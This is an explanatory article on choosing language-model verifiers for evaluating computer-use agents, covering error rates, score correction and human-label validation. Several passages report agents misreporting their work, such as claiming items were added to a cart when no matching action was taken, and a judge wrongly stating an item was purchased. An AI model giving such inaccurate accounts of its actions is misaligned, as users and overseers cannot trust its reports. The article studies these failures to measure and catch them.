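# Choosing a strong model as verifier when evaluating language model agents

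## What does a verifier do in the evaluation of an agent?

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It clicks, types, scrolls or runs commands until it reports that the task is complete or runs out of steps. Developers build such agents to shop, fill in forms, look up prices and edit files. After each attempt, a *verifier* checks whether the agent succeeded. The verifier can be a person or a short program that inspects a database. Since 2024, researchers have often used another language model, which receives a record of the attempt and returns a verdict. Many papers call this model a "judge".

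### One task, from instruction to score

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to "add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart".

The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the shop's front page. Its language model returns an action, such as typing "opaque phone case" into the search box. Ordinary software executes the action in the browser, and the model receives a screenshot of the changed page. This cycle repeats. Suppose the results appear in no particular order, and the agent opens a black case for $6.99 near the top, clicks "Add to Cart" and ends with the message that the cheapest opaque case is now in the cart. It never sorted the list by price, and a black case for $5.49 is on the second page. This example is invented, but *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent looking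 for the cheapest product may settle for a cheap one that happens to be on the screen.

A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action, and T is the number of steps. T can range from a handful for a simple form to several hundred for a long workflow. A verifier is a function V(g, τ) that takes the goal g and the trajectory τ and returns a score, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

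In practice the verifier's language model, its *backbone*, rarely receives all of τ. The designer of the verifier writes the instructions and decides which evidence goes in, and designs differ a good deal. Rosset and colleagues compare their own Universal Verifier with two earlier ones:

| Verifier | Backbone | Screenshots | List of actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator | GPT-4o | all, or the last 30 if there are more | no | yes |
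| WebJudge | o4-mini | those rated most relevant to the task | yes | no |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | those rated most relevant to each success criterion | yes | yes |

In the phone case example, the WebVoyager evaluator receives the agent's claim to have found the cheapest case but no list of its actions, so the backbone has to determine from the screenshots alone that the agent never sorted the results. WebJudge withholds the agent's final answer because agents sometimes make false claims in it.

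The backbone then writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a simple text-matching rule converts the verdict into a 1 or a 0. The correct verdict here is 0, but the verifier can't be relied on to give it. Andrade and colleagues show a model verifier approving a flawed attempt at this same task and writing a justification for its approval.

A benchmark repeats the procedure over hundreds of tasks and reports the share that passed. The WebVoyager benchmark, for instance, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites. The reported success rate can depend heavily on the verifier. Rosset and colleagues rescored existing trajectories on those tasks, so the agents' behaviour was identical under both verifiers. An agent running on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own verifier and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, the rate fell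 from 74.6% to 37.9%. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier and treat it as the reference, so the gap alone does not show which number is closer to the truth, but it is larger than many of the differences between agents that benchmarks are meant to measure.

### Programs, rubrics and two kinds of label

Researchers who control the website can verify the result without a model. A *programmatic check* is code that inspects a file, a database or the state of an application and returns a score. WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents, has a handwritten check for each of its 812 tasks. In the phone case, a script could compare the product number in the cart with the correct one. Other checks inspect only the agent's answer. In one task from *APPSim-Bench* (2026), the agent must find the cheapest electronics item in the cart of a simulated Amazon app and report its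 name and price, and the check searches the reply for the expected words.

Such scripts have access that no outside observer has, and researchers often call them "oracles", but they can be wrong. When Andrade and colleagues used the scripts of VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images, they first had to fix faulty text matching, wrong reference answers and requirements that did not fit the task as worded.

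A model verifier can also work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the phone case might give 3 points for finding opaque cases, 4 for identifying the cheapest and 3 for putting the chosen case in the cart. The agent in the example above earns 3 + 0 + 3, or 6 out of 10. It keeps the last 3 points because Rosset and colleagues grade each criterion separately, so that an early mistake does not lower the agent's score on later criteria. Their process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. If the user had added "or a transparent one if there are no opaque ones", the criterion for the transparent case would not count toward either total as long as the shop had opaque cases in stock.

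That fraction yields a *process label*, which describes how well the agent acted given what it could control. The *outcome label* is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted, or in Rosset and colleagues' wording, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The two labels usually agree, but they differ when something in the environment blocks the agent. Suppose the agent sorts by price and finds the right case, but the shop then requires a login the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this. The process score is 10 out of 10, but the outcome is a failure because the cart is empty. Someone who wants to know how useful the agent is needs the outcome label, but a developer who trains on outcomes alone would penalise the agent for the shop's login page.

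### Why there is often no answer key

A program can check the answer to a maths problem by comparing it with a reference, but tasks on a computer often have no answer that can be checked this way. The phone case shows most of the reasons.

An agent can often complete a task in many valid ways. To find a product by price, for example, it could sort the results, set a price filter or read every page. Early benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this method penalises any sensible departure from the recording and ignores where the agent's own actions lead. Checks on the final state have a milder form of the same weakness. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which an agent must find a listing for a Google Pixel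 phone and post an offer. A rule written around one listing fails an agent that finds another valid one. They compared the official rules of several benchmarks with expert judgement and found that the rules tend to understate how often agents succeed.

Requests are also vague. A request for something opaque, for example, may not specify how opaque it must be. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user named Resy, and whether an answer about the location of the NeurIPS 2025 conference may leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City. They decide such cases by the user's main intent, which is sensible but is still a judgement that another team could make differently.

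The web also keeps changing as prices move and products sell out. He and colleagues could write a complete and reasonably stable list of correct answers for only 22.3% of their tasks. For the rest, such as summaries or current flight prices, they could give only examples of acceptable answers.

An agent can produce the correct end result and still cause harmful side effects. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a customer who wanted some shirts and sneakers. The final cart held every item the customer had chosen, but only about a third of its contents matched the request. A check for the presence of the right items would have passed it. Rosset and colleagues found a similar problem when a user wanted only a comparison of shipping options for a car part and the agent put the part in the cart. Such side effects are hard to list in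 advance, so their verifier makes a separate pass over the trajectory to look for them.

Finally, the screen may not show the evidence a verifier needs. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that look finished but were never saved, and operations that fail without a warning. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this evidence. In another of the e-commerce conversations, a customer asked an agent running on Qwen3-30B for a trucker cap and a beanie. The agent said that it had added both, but it had not yet made any matching call to the cart.

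### What people use the verdict for

The most visible use of a verifier is scoring a benchmark, as in the walk-through above. Here the verifier judges each attempt after it ends, so the verdict does not affect the attempt.

Developers also use verifiers to train agents. They let an agent attempt many tasks, keep the trajectories that the verifier passes, and train a model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues did this for iPhone tasks, for which no training data or benchmark environment existed, and improved the agent's success rate by about 75% in relative terms. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a larger setup with three model verifiers. One checks from text alone whether the actions and the answer fit the task, another scores the trajectory against a rubric, and a third compares the final answer with the screenshots, mainly to catch invented claims. Each verifier cost an estimated three cents at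 most per trajectory, a major advantage over paying people. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is the reward, so training makes whatever earned a pass more likely.

A verifier's verdicts can also guide an agent's work. In the simpler method, the verifier judges a finished attempt, and if it failed, the agent writes itself a note on what went wrong and tries again. Pan and colleagues used this method to raise the success rate of a GPT-4 agent on WebArena by up to 29% in relative terms. The verifier can also comment during the attempt, for example by pointing out that the phone cases are unsorted, so that the agent goes back to fix the problem. Andrade and colleagues used an improved verifier this way and gained 9 percentage points on VisualWebArena and 5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

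A wrong verdict does different harm in each of these uses, so a verifier that is good enough for one may be a bad choice for another.

### How language models came to do the checking

The use of language models as judges began with chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had strong language models choose the better of two chat answers and compared their choices with people's. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Unlike a chat answer, which is all on the page, an agent's work is spread over dozens of screens.

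He and colleagues applied the idea to web agents in January 2024. Their evaluator was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and it received the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. On 300 tasks, it agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time when it had all the screenshots and 75.3% when it had only the last one. With all the screenshots, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, the same as among the human annotators before they discussed their differences.

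Three months later, Pan and colleagues tested several model evaluators on web and phone tasks. Their proposed variants matched the reference verdicts in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. On WebArena the best evaluator reached 82.1%, but the agent succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a verifier that marked every attempt as a failure would have scored about 85%. The later gains from training and retrying are better evidence than these agreement rates that the verdicts carried information.

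*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows the WebVoyager procedure with the last 15 screenshots, but uses GPT-4o because GPT-4V, the model He and colleagues mainly relied on, is no longer available. This change affects the measured success rate. When He and colleagues compared the two models as verifiers of their GPT-4V agent, GPT-4o passed 63.0% of the attempts and GPT-4V passed 57.1%.

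By 2026 it had become normal to use the same model as both agent and verifier. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on live phone and desktop environments, published in October 2026, the agents and verifiers all ran on Google's gemini-3-flash-preview. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark from Apple, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as agents and used one of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to judge them all, including itself. It passed 33.7% of its own attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a reasonable choice of judge because, among the candidates, it had agreed best with human experts and had wrongly passed the fewest failed attempts.

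The verifier may, however, share the agent's limits. A model that mistakes a translucent grey phone case for an opaque one while shopping may well make the same mistake while checking, and its approval adds little to the agent's own claim. The verifier may also favour a way of working or of phrasing an answer because it would have produced the same. The evidence on that is mixed. In 2024 He and colleagues found that each of three models, acting as evaluator, gave the highest success rate to the agent that ran on that same model. But Ma and colleagues checked their Claude judge against judges from two other developers and found no sign that it favoured Claude agents.

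## What do a verifier's mistakes do to the result?

A verifier can pass an attempt that failed or fail one that succeeded. The first mistake raises the reported success rate and the second lowers it, and the size of each effect depends on how often the agent really succeeds.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and truly succeeds at 400 of them. A verifier goes through the attempts with this result:

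| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 304 | 96 | 400 |
| Attempt failed | 270 | 330 | 600 |
| Total | 574 | 426 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the verifier passes, here 270/600 = 0.45. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of successful attempts that it fails, 96/400 = 0.24. *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that succeeded, 304/574 = 0.53, so almost half of the attempts this verifier passes are failures.

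The verifier judges 634 attempts correctly, or 63.4%. A verifier that passed 57.4% of attempts at random would judge 0.574 × 0.4 + 0.426 × 0.6 = 48.5% of them correctly. *Cohen's kappa* is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.634 − 0.485)/(1 − 0.485) = 0.29.

The 1,000 tasks are hypothetical, but the error rates come from Rosset and colleagues, who measured the WebVoyager evaluator, running on GPT-4o, against human labels on 140 attempts by Fara-7B. On the same 140, their own Universal Verifier rejected more of the successful attempts than the WebVoyager evaluator did (an FNR of 0.32) but approved almost none of the failed ones (an FPR of 0.01).

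Precision and kappa also depend on the share of attempts that succeeded, so they are hard to compare across datasets. On a second set of 106 attempts, the WebVoyager evaluator's kappa was 0.13, down from 0.31 on the first. The published accuracies imply that about 58% of attempts succeeded in the first set and about 17% in the second. If the evaluator's error rates had stayed the same, the lower success rate alone would have reduced kappa to about 0.17.

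Papers also use these terms differently. *StructAgent* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, checks its judge on 150 web attempts and reports 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives. These are shares of all 150 attempts (7 and 14 mistakes). The paper calls the judge "conservative", but the counts of mistakes alone aren't enough to establish that, because the FPR depends on how many attempts failed. It would be 7% if 100 had failed, but 23% if only 30 had, which is well above the FNR and would make the judge lenient.

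### From mistakes to a wrong score

Let p be the agent's true success rate. The verifier passes a share 1 − FNR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so the measured rate is

p_measured = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

If an agent's true success rate is 40%, the WebVoyager evaluator gives a measured rate of 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 57.4%, and the Universal Verifier gives 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 27.8%. The Universal Verifier is much better by almost any measure, with a kappa of 0.71 in this example, but its score is still 12 points too low because it rejects about a third of the successes and wrongly passes too few failures to make up for them.

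The same formula can be written as p_measured = FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR). The term in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. J is 0.31 for the WebVoyager evaluator and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. If an agent's true success rate rises by 10 points, its measured rate rises by only 3.1 points under the first verifier and 6.7 under the second, so a developer could easily mistake a real improvement for noise.

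*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's score is too high when its true success rate is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. This threshold is 65% for the WebVoyager evaluator, so it overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of very good ones. For the Universal Verifier the threshold is 3%, so nearly every agent gets a score below its true rate.

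When a verifier makes as many false positives as false negatives, they cancel, and the score is right even if many verdicts are wrong. In *StructAgent*, the judge was wrong about 21 of 150 attempts (14%), but the success rate was off by only 4.7 points because the 7 false positives offset half of the 14 false negatives. That may be accurate enough for a benchmark score, but not for choosing individual attempts to train on.

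### Three benchmarks, scored twice

Besides the WebVoyager attempts described earlier, Rosset and colleagues rescored attempts by the same two agents on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, two other sets of web tasks. Each row covers between 276 and 599 attempts.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's own verifier | Success rate, Universal Verifier | FPR of own verifier, judged by Universal Verifier |
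|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 0.60 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 0.72 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 0.23 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 0.49 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 0.25 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 0.49 |

Changing the verifier moves every score by 13 to 37 points. GPT-5 stays ahead throughout, but its lead grows from 16 points to 33 on WebVoyager and shrinks from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench.

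No person labelled these attempts. In the human-labelled sets, the Universal Verifier rejected about a third of the successful attempts, so some of the "false positives" in the last column are probably successes that it wrongly rejected. The true success rates may well lie between the two verifiers' figures.

The verifiers may also use different definitions of success. The Universal Verifier's process label credits an agent for acting well even when the website blocks it. Fara-7B succeeded on 39.6% of WebTailBench attempts under this label, the same rate as under the benchmark's own verifier, but the two gave different verdicts on 24% of the attempts.

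Human evaluation also suggests that published scores were too high. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people judge web agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web and found success rates far below those that developers had published for WebVoyager. The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the verifier.

### When the worse agent comes out ahead

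If a verifier makes mistakes at the same rates for every agent, its scores are wrong but it still ranks the agents correctly as long as J is above zero, because the measured success rate then rises with the true one. The ranking can be wrong when error rates differ between agents, as they do in the table above, where the FPR is higher for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B on all three benchmarks.

Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 45%. The verifier rejects 10% of each agent's successes, but it passes 10% of A's failures and 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing final reports. A scores 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 50%, and B scores 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57%. The worse agent leads by 7 points, and running more tasks would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

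Lù and colleagues found such a reversal on WebArena. Experts put the success rate of a GPT-4o agent at 42.3% and that of an agent on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. It overrated the Qwen2.5-VL agent by 19 points and the GPT-4o agent, which shared its model, by 8. The percentages fit 78 tasks per agent, so the agents were two tasks apart in the judge's ranking and seven apart in the experts'.

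The benchmark's official scripts reversed the ranking of the same two models, scoring GPT-4o at 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL at 29.5%. This happened because the scripts produced more false negatives for GPT-4o, rejecting a larger share of its valid work.

### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (p_measured − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR)

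Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, it brings both 57.4% and 27.8% back to 40%.

The WebVoyager scores make a harder test. Two verifiers judged the same attempts, so a sound correction should bring their scores to the same number. The error rates can come from either of the two human-labelled sets that Rosset and colleagues collected, both made up of Fara-7B's attempts. In the Online-Mind2Web set, the WebVoyager evaluator had an FNR of 0.12 and an FPR of 0.60, and the Universal Verifier had 0.31 and 0.08. Rosset and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves, but it needs only their published figures:

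| Source of the error rates | Agent | WebVoyager evaluator, corrected | Universal Verifier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 attempts on WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 95% | 55% |
| 140 attempts on WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 147% | 104% |
| 106 attempts on Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 52% | 49% |
| 106 attempts on Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 109% | 103% |

For Fara-7B, the Online-Mind2Web error rates bring the two scores to within 3 points of each other, while the WebTailBench rates leave them 40 points apart. For GPT-5, every result is above 100%, which is impossible. The most likely explanation is that error rates measured on one agent and set of tasks do not hold for another. The rates are also imprecise. The Online-Mind2Web set contains only about 18 successes, so the Universal Verifier's true FNR, measured at 0.31, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

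Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this imprecision into account. Let n be the number of attempts that only the verifier scored, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[p_measured(1 − p_measured)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FNR − FPR)²

The first term reflects the limited number of scored attempts, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the FPR and the FNR. Dividing by the square of J makes all three larger.

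With a true rate of 40%, 1,000 scored attempts and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval around the corrected rate is about ±24 points for the WebVoyager evaluator and about ±7 points for the Universal Verifier. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen attempts without a verifier, the interval would also be about ±7 points. The correction removes bias, but in this case even the better verifier gives no more precision than the same number of human labels alone.

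Lee and colleagues find that when the two error rates are equal, a verifier helps only if both are below about 15%, even with unlimited scored attempts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chat answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a different set of chat comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

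The correction has no solution at J = 0, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case from its proof. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that even at a J of about 0.44, small errors in the estimated rates grew into large errors in the result, and the WebVoyager evaluator's J is lower still, at 0.31. In an extreme case described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can correct a reported failure rate of zero from such a judge, because the rate would be zero whether the agent made no mistakes or the judge missed them all.

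The correction also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same on the labelled set as on the attempts being scored. The success rates don't have to match. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of successes in the labelled set between 30% and 70%, the corrected score stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average. It is a much bigger problem if the verifier's error rates differ between agents.

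*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a judge's errors can distort a comparison between two models, though it used exam questions rather than agent tasks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the error larger. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

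An alternative called prediction-powered inference did better. It starts from each model's success rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts that rate using the judge's verdicts on the rest, giving them little weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points rather than 5.

Correction can also damage a ranking that was already good. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the exact human ranking, but the corrected scores gave it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave it in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in 46%, because the noise from using so few labels outweighed the bias that the correction removed. With 40% of the labels, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the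 share of splits with the exact human ranking from 61% to 75%.

Fiedler recommends measuring the verifier's error rates separately for each model under comparison and publishing them with their uncertainty intervals. If the rates are high or clearly differ between models, the remedy is to make a weaker claim, not to pick the estimator that gives the preferred result.

### What gets into the training data

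A developer who trains on the attempts that a verifier passes cares mainly about precision. In terms of the error rates,

precision = p(1 − FNR)/[p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

But developers often want this data for tasks at which their agent is still bad. Suppose the agent succeeds at 200 of 1,000 tasks. With the error rates from the WebTailBench set, the WebVoyager evaluator would pass 152 of the successes and 360 of the 800 failures, for a precision of about 30%. The Universal Verifier would pass 136 successes and 8 failures, for a precision of about 94%. Using the Universal Verifier instead of the WebVoyager evaluator therefore gives the developer 16 fewer good examples and 352 fewer bad ones.

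When a verifier selects training data, its false positive rate (FPR) matters far more than its false negative rate (FNR), because an accepted failure teaches the agent to do the wrong thing. A developer can replace a rejected success by running more attempts, unless the verifier keeps rejecting successes on the same kind of task, which removes that kind of task from the training data.

However, the 94% precision depends heavily on an FPR of 0.01, which Rosset and colleagues estimated from only roughly 60 failed attempts. On the Online-Mind2Web set, the Universal Verifier's FPR was 0.08. With its error rates from that set, precision at the same 20% success rate would be about 68%. Failures outnumber successes four to one at that success rate, so a few points of FPR can determine whether the training data is mostly clean.

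Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure for this reason. In April 2025, none of the 12 judges they tested reached 70% precision across their five benchmarks, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge approved were failures. They considered this precision too low for selecting training data.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), on the training of Microsoft's later web agents, describes a stricter filter that keeps an attempt only if it passes three verifiers. On live websites, one of them is the Universal Verifier. For tasks that change data on simulated websites, a language model instead compares the database before and after the attempt to check that the agent made only the intended change. This comparison produces fewer labeling errors than the Universal Verifier, which is partly why the developers prefer simulated tasks where possible.

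## How is a candidate verifier tested against human judgement?

The error rates in the previous section came from comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels for the same trajectories. Researchers collect trajectories, preferably from several agents, and people label each one as a success or a failure without seeing the verifier's verdict. The researchers check how much these people agree with one another, then compare the verifier with them. Published tests differ a good deal in how carefully researchers carried out each step, and shortcuts usually make the verifier look better than it is.

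### A small test from start to finish

Ma and colleagues tested the Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge of MM-ToolSandBox against human labels. Agents in that benchmark read images sent by a simulated user and call software tools in response. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 trajectories, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.78. If the experts had agreed only slightly better than chance, their labels would not have been a stable standard, and a verifier's agreement with them would have meant little.

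The majority vote of the three experts became the reference label. The published rates are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: success | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts: failure | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 86 of the 100 trajectories, for a kappa of 0.71. It passed 2 of the 56 failures (an FPR of 4%) but rejected 12 of the 44 successes (an FNR of 27%), so Ma and colleagues advise treating the benchmark's success rates as lower bounds. Because the sample had only 56 failures, the true FPR could plausibly be from 1% to 12%.

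Comparing the judge's kappa of 0.71 with the experts' 0.78 slightly favours the judge. The judge's kappa measures its agreement with the majority of three experts, which excludes any one expert's slips, while the experts' kappa measures their agreement with one another. It would be fairer to compare the judge with each expert in turn.

### Twelve judges on 1,302 trajectories

Lù and colleagues released a much larger test, AgentRewardBench, in April 2025. Its 1,302 trajectories come from agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks come from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (which uses live websites), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (which use business software).

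Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the trajectories. For each one, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck in a loop. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and they could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first annotator 89.3% of the time on whether an attempt succeeded. Since that agent succeeded about 42% of the time, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78, the same as among Ma and colleagues' experts. It doesn't directly measure how reliable the labels are for the other agents or for the business software.

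Lù and colleagues set aside 51 tasks for development and tested 12 judges on the remaining 300. Some of the results are below. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the evaluator passes, or 1 − FNR.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules of the benchmarks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
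| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, given the final page as text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design, on Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The rules can fail successful attempts. One WebArena rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence. The judges tend to make the opposite mistake and pass incomplete attempts. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it. A GPT-4o judge passed the attempt and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

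No judge reached 70% precision. The best scored 69.8%, but it approved roughly 360 attempts, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way and the order of the top few judges means little. Precision varied more with the type of task. The same GPT-4o judge scored 94.6% on WorkArena and 63.0% on VisualWebArena, so a team should test a verifier on tasks like those it will have to judge. The judges date from spring 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of their backbones, so these results don't establish a 70% limit for current verifiers.

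### When the labels are wrong

A year later, Rosset and colleagues checked some of the AgentRewardBench labels. One expert reviewed 30 random trajectories that the annotators had labelled as successes and in which the agent had stopped by itself. The expert considered 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

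The 27% is the share of labelled successes that were wrong. Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that would be the share of failed attempts that the annotators had labelled as successes. With 30 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. One person judged the cases, following the guidelines of a team that had built a strict verifier, so some of the eight labels judged wrong may reflect a different standard rather than an oversight. The check covered only labelled successes, so it can't show how many labelled failures were really successes.

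Even so, errors of this kind would distort the scores of every verifier tested on the set. Passing one of these attempts counts as a correct judgement and rejecting one counts as a false negative, so lenient verifiers score higher than they should and strict ones lower. If 27% of the labelled successes are actually failures, a verifier that agreed with Rosset and colleagues' expert every time would have a recall of 73%.

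### Labels before and after seeing the verdict

Rosset and colleagues also published their own labelled set, CUAVerifierBench, in April 2026. It contains 246 attempts, all by the Fara-7B agent, with human labels for both outcome and process.

In-house experts labelled the first 140 attempts, all at tasks from WebTailBench. The developers of the Universal Verifier also used these attempts to improve it, raising its kappa on them from near zero to about 0.7 over three weeks and 32 experiments. Because they had fitted the design to this set, the kappa of 0.64 that they report for it is probably higher than new attempts would give.

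The other 106 attempts, at tasks from Online-Mind2Web, are a better test. Outside annotators, managed by the company Browserbase, first practised on 10 attempts with known answers. Two annotators then labelled each attempt in two stages. In the blind stage they saw the task, the trajectory and the Universal Verifier's list of criteria, but no scores. In the informed stage they saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The blind stage was not completely blind, because the criteria came from the verifier and may have influenced what the annotators looked for.

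| Outcome labels on the 106 attempts | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Kappa between Universal Verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| FNR of Universal Verifier | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| FPR of Universal Verifier | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Rosset and colleagues' claim that their verifier "agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other" holds only for annotators who already knew the verifier's verdict. They support it with a kappa of 0.58 against these informed labels, averaged over three runs, which is slightly above the 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. Against the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators at that stage.

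According to the published rates, the verifier passed about 15 of the 106 attempts. The annotators counted about 30 successes before they saw its verdicts and about 17 afterwards. They changed 34 individual outcome judgements, 33 of them to match the verifier. Of those 33, 31 went from success to failure.

The annotators may have been right to change their minds. One of them described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator first passed the attempt because the agent had set the filters correctly, but the results included a cheaper car, which anyone can confirm from the screenshot. This suggests that at least some of the blind labels were too generous, and that the blind kappa understates how good the verifier is.

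But a detailed argument for failure can also persuade someone whose first judgement was correct, and this design can't separate the two effects. Showing the annotators a few deliberately wrong verdicts would have revealed how easily they could be persuaded. Alternatively, a new person could settle each disagreement after reading both arguments, without knowing which came from the verifier.

Rosset and colleagues also used the informed labels to score the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge on the same 106 attempts, and the previous section's error rates for this set are based on those labels. When an annotator changed a success to a failure after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, any other verifier that had passed the attempt gained a false positive. The labels therefore probably exaggerate the Universal Verifier's lead on this set, where its kappa is 0.58, against 0.26 for WebJudge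 and 0.13 for the WebVoyager evaluator. The published blind figures cover only the Universal Verifier, so we can't tell from them by how much.

Annotators agreed less about process than about outcome. Their kappa for whether the agent had acted well was 0.45 in the blind stage and 0.40 in the informed stage, so seeing the verifier's reasoning did not help them agree. When labels are this uncertain, even an excellent process verifier will appear to make many mistakes.

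### Testing a verifier step by step

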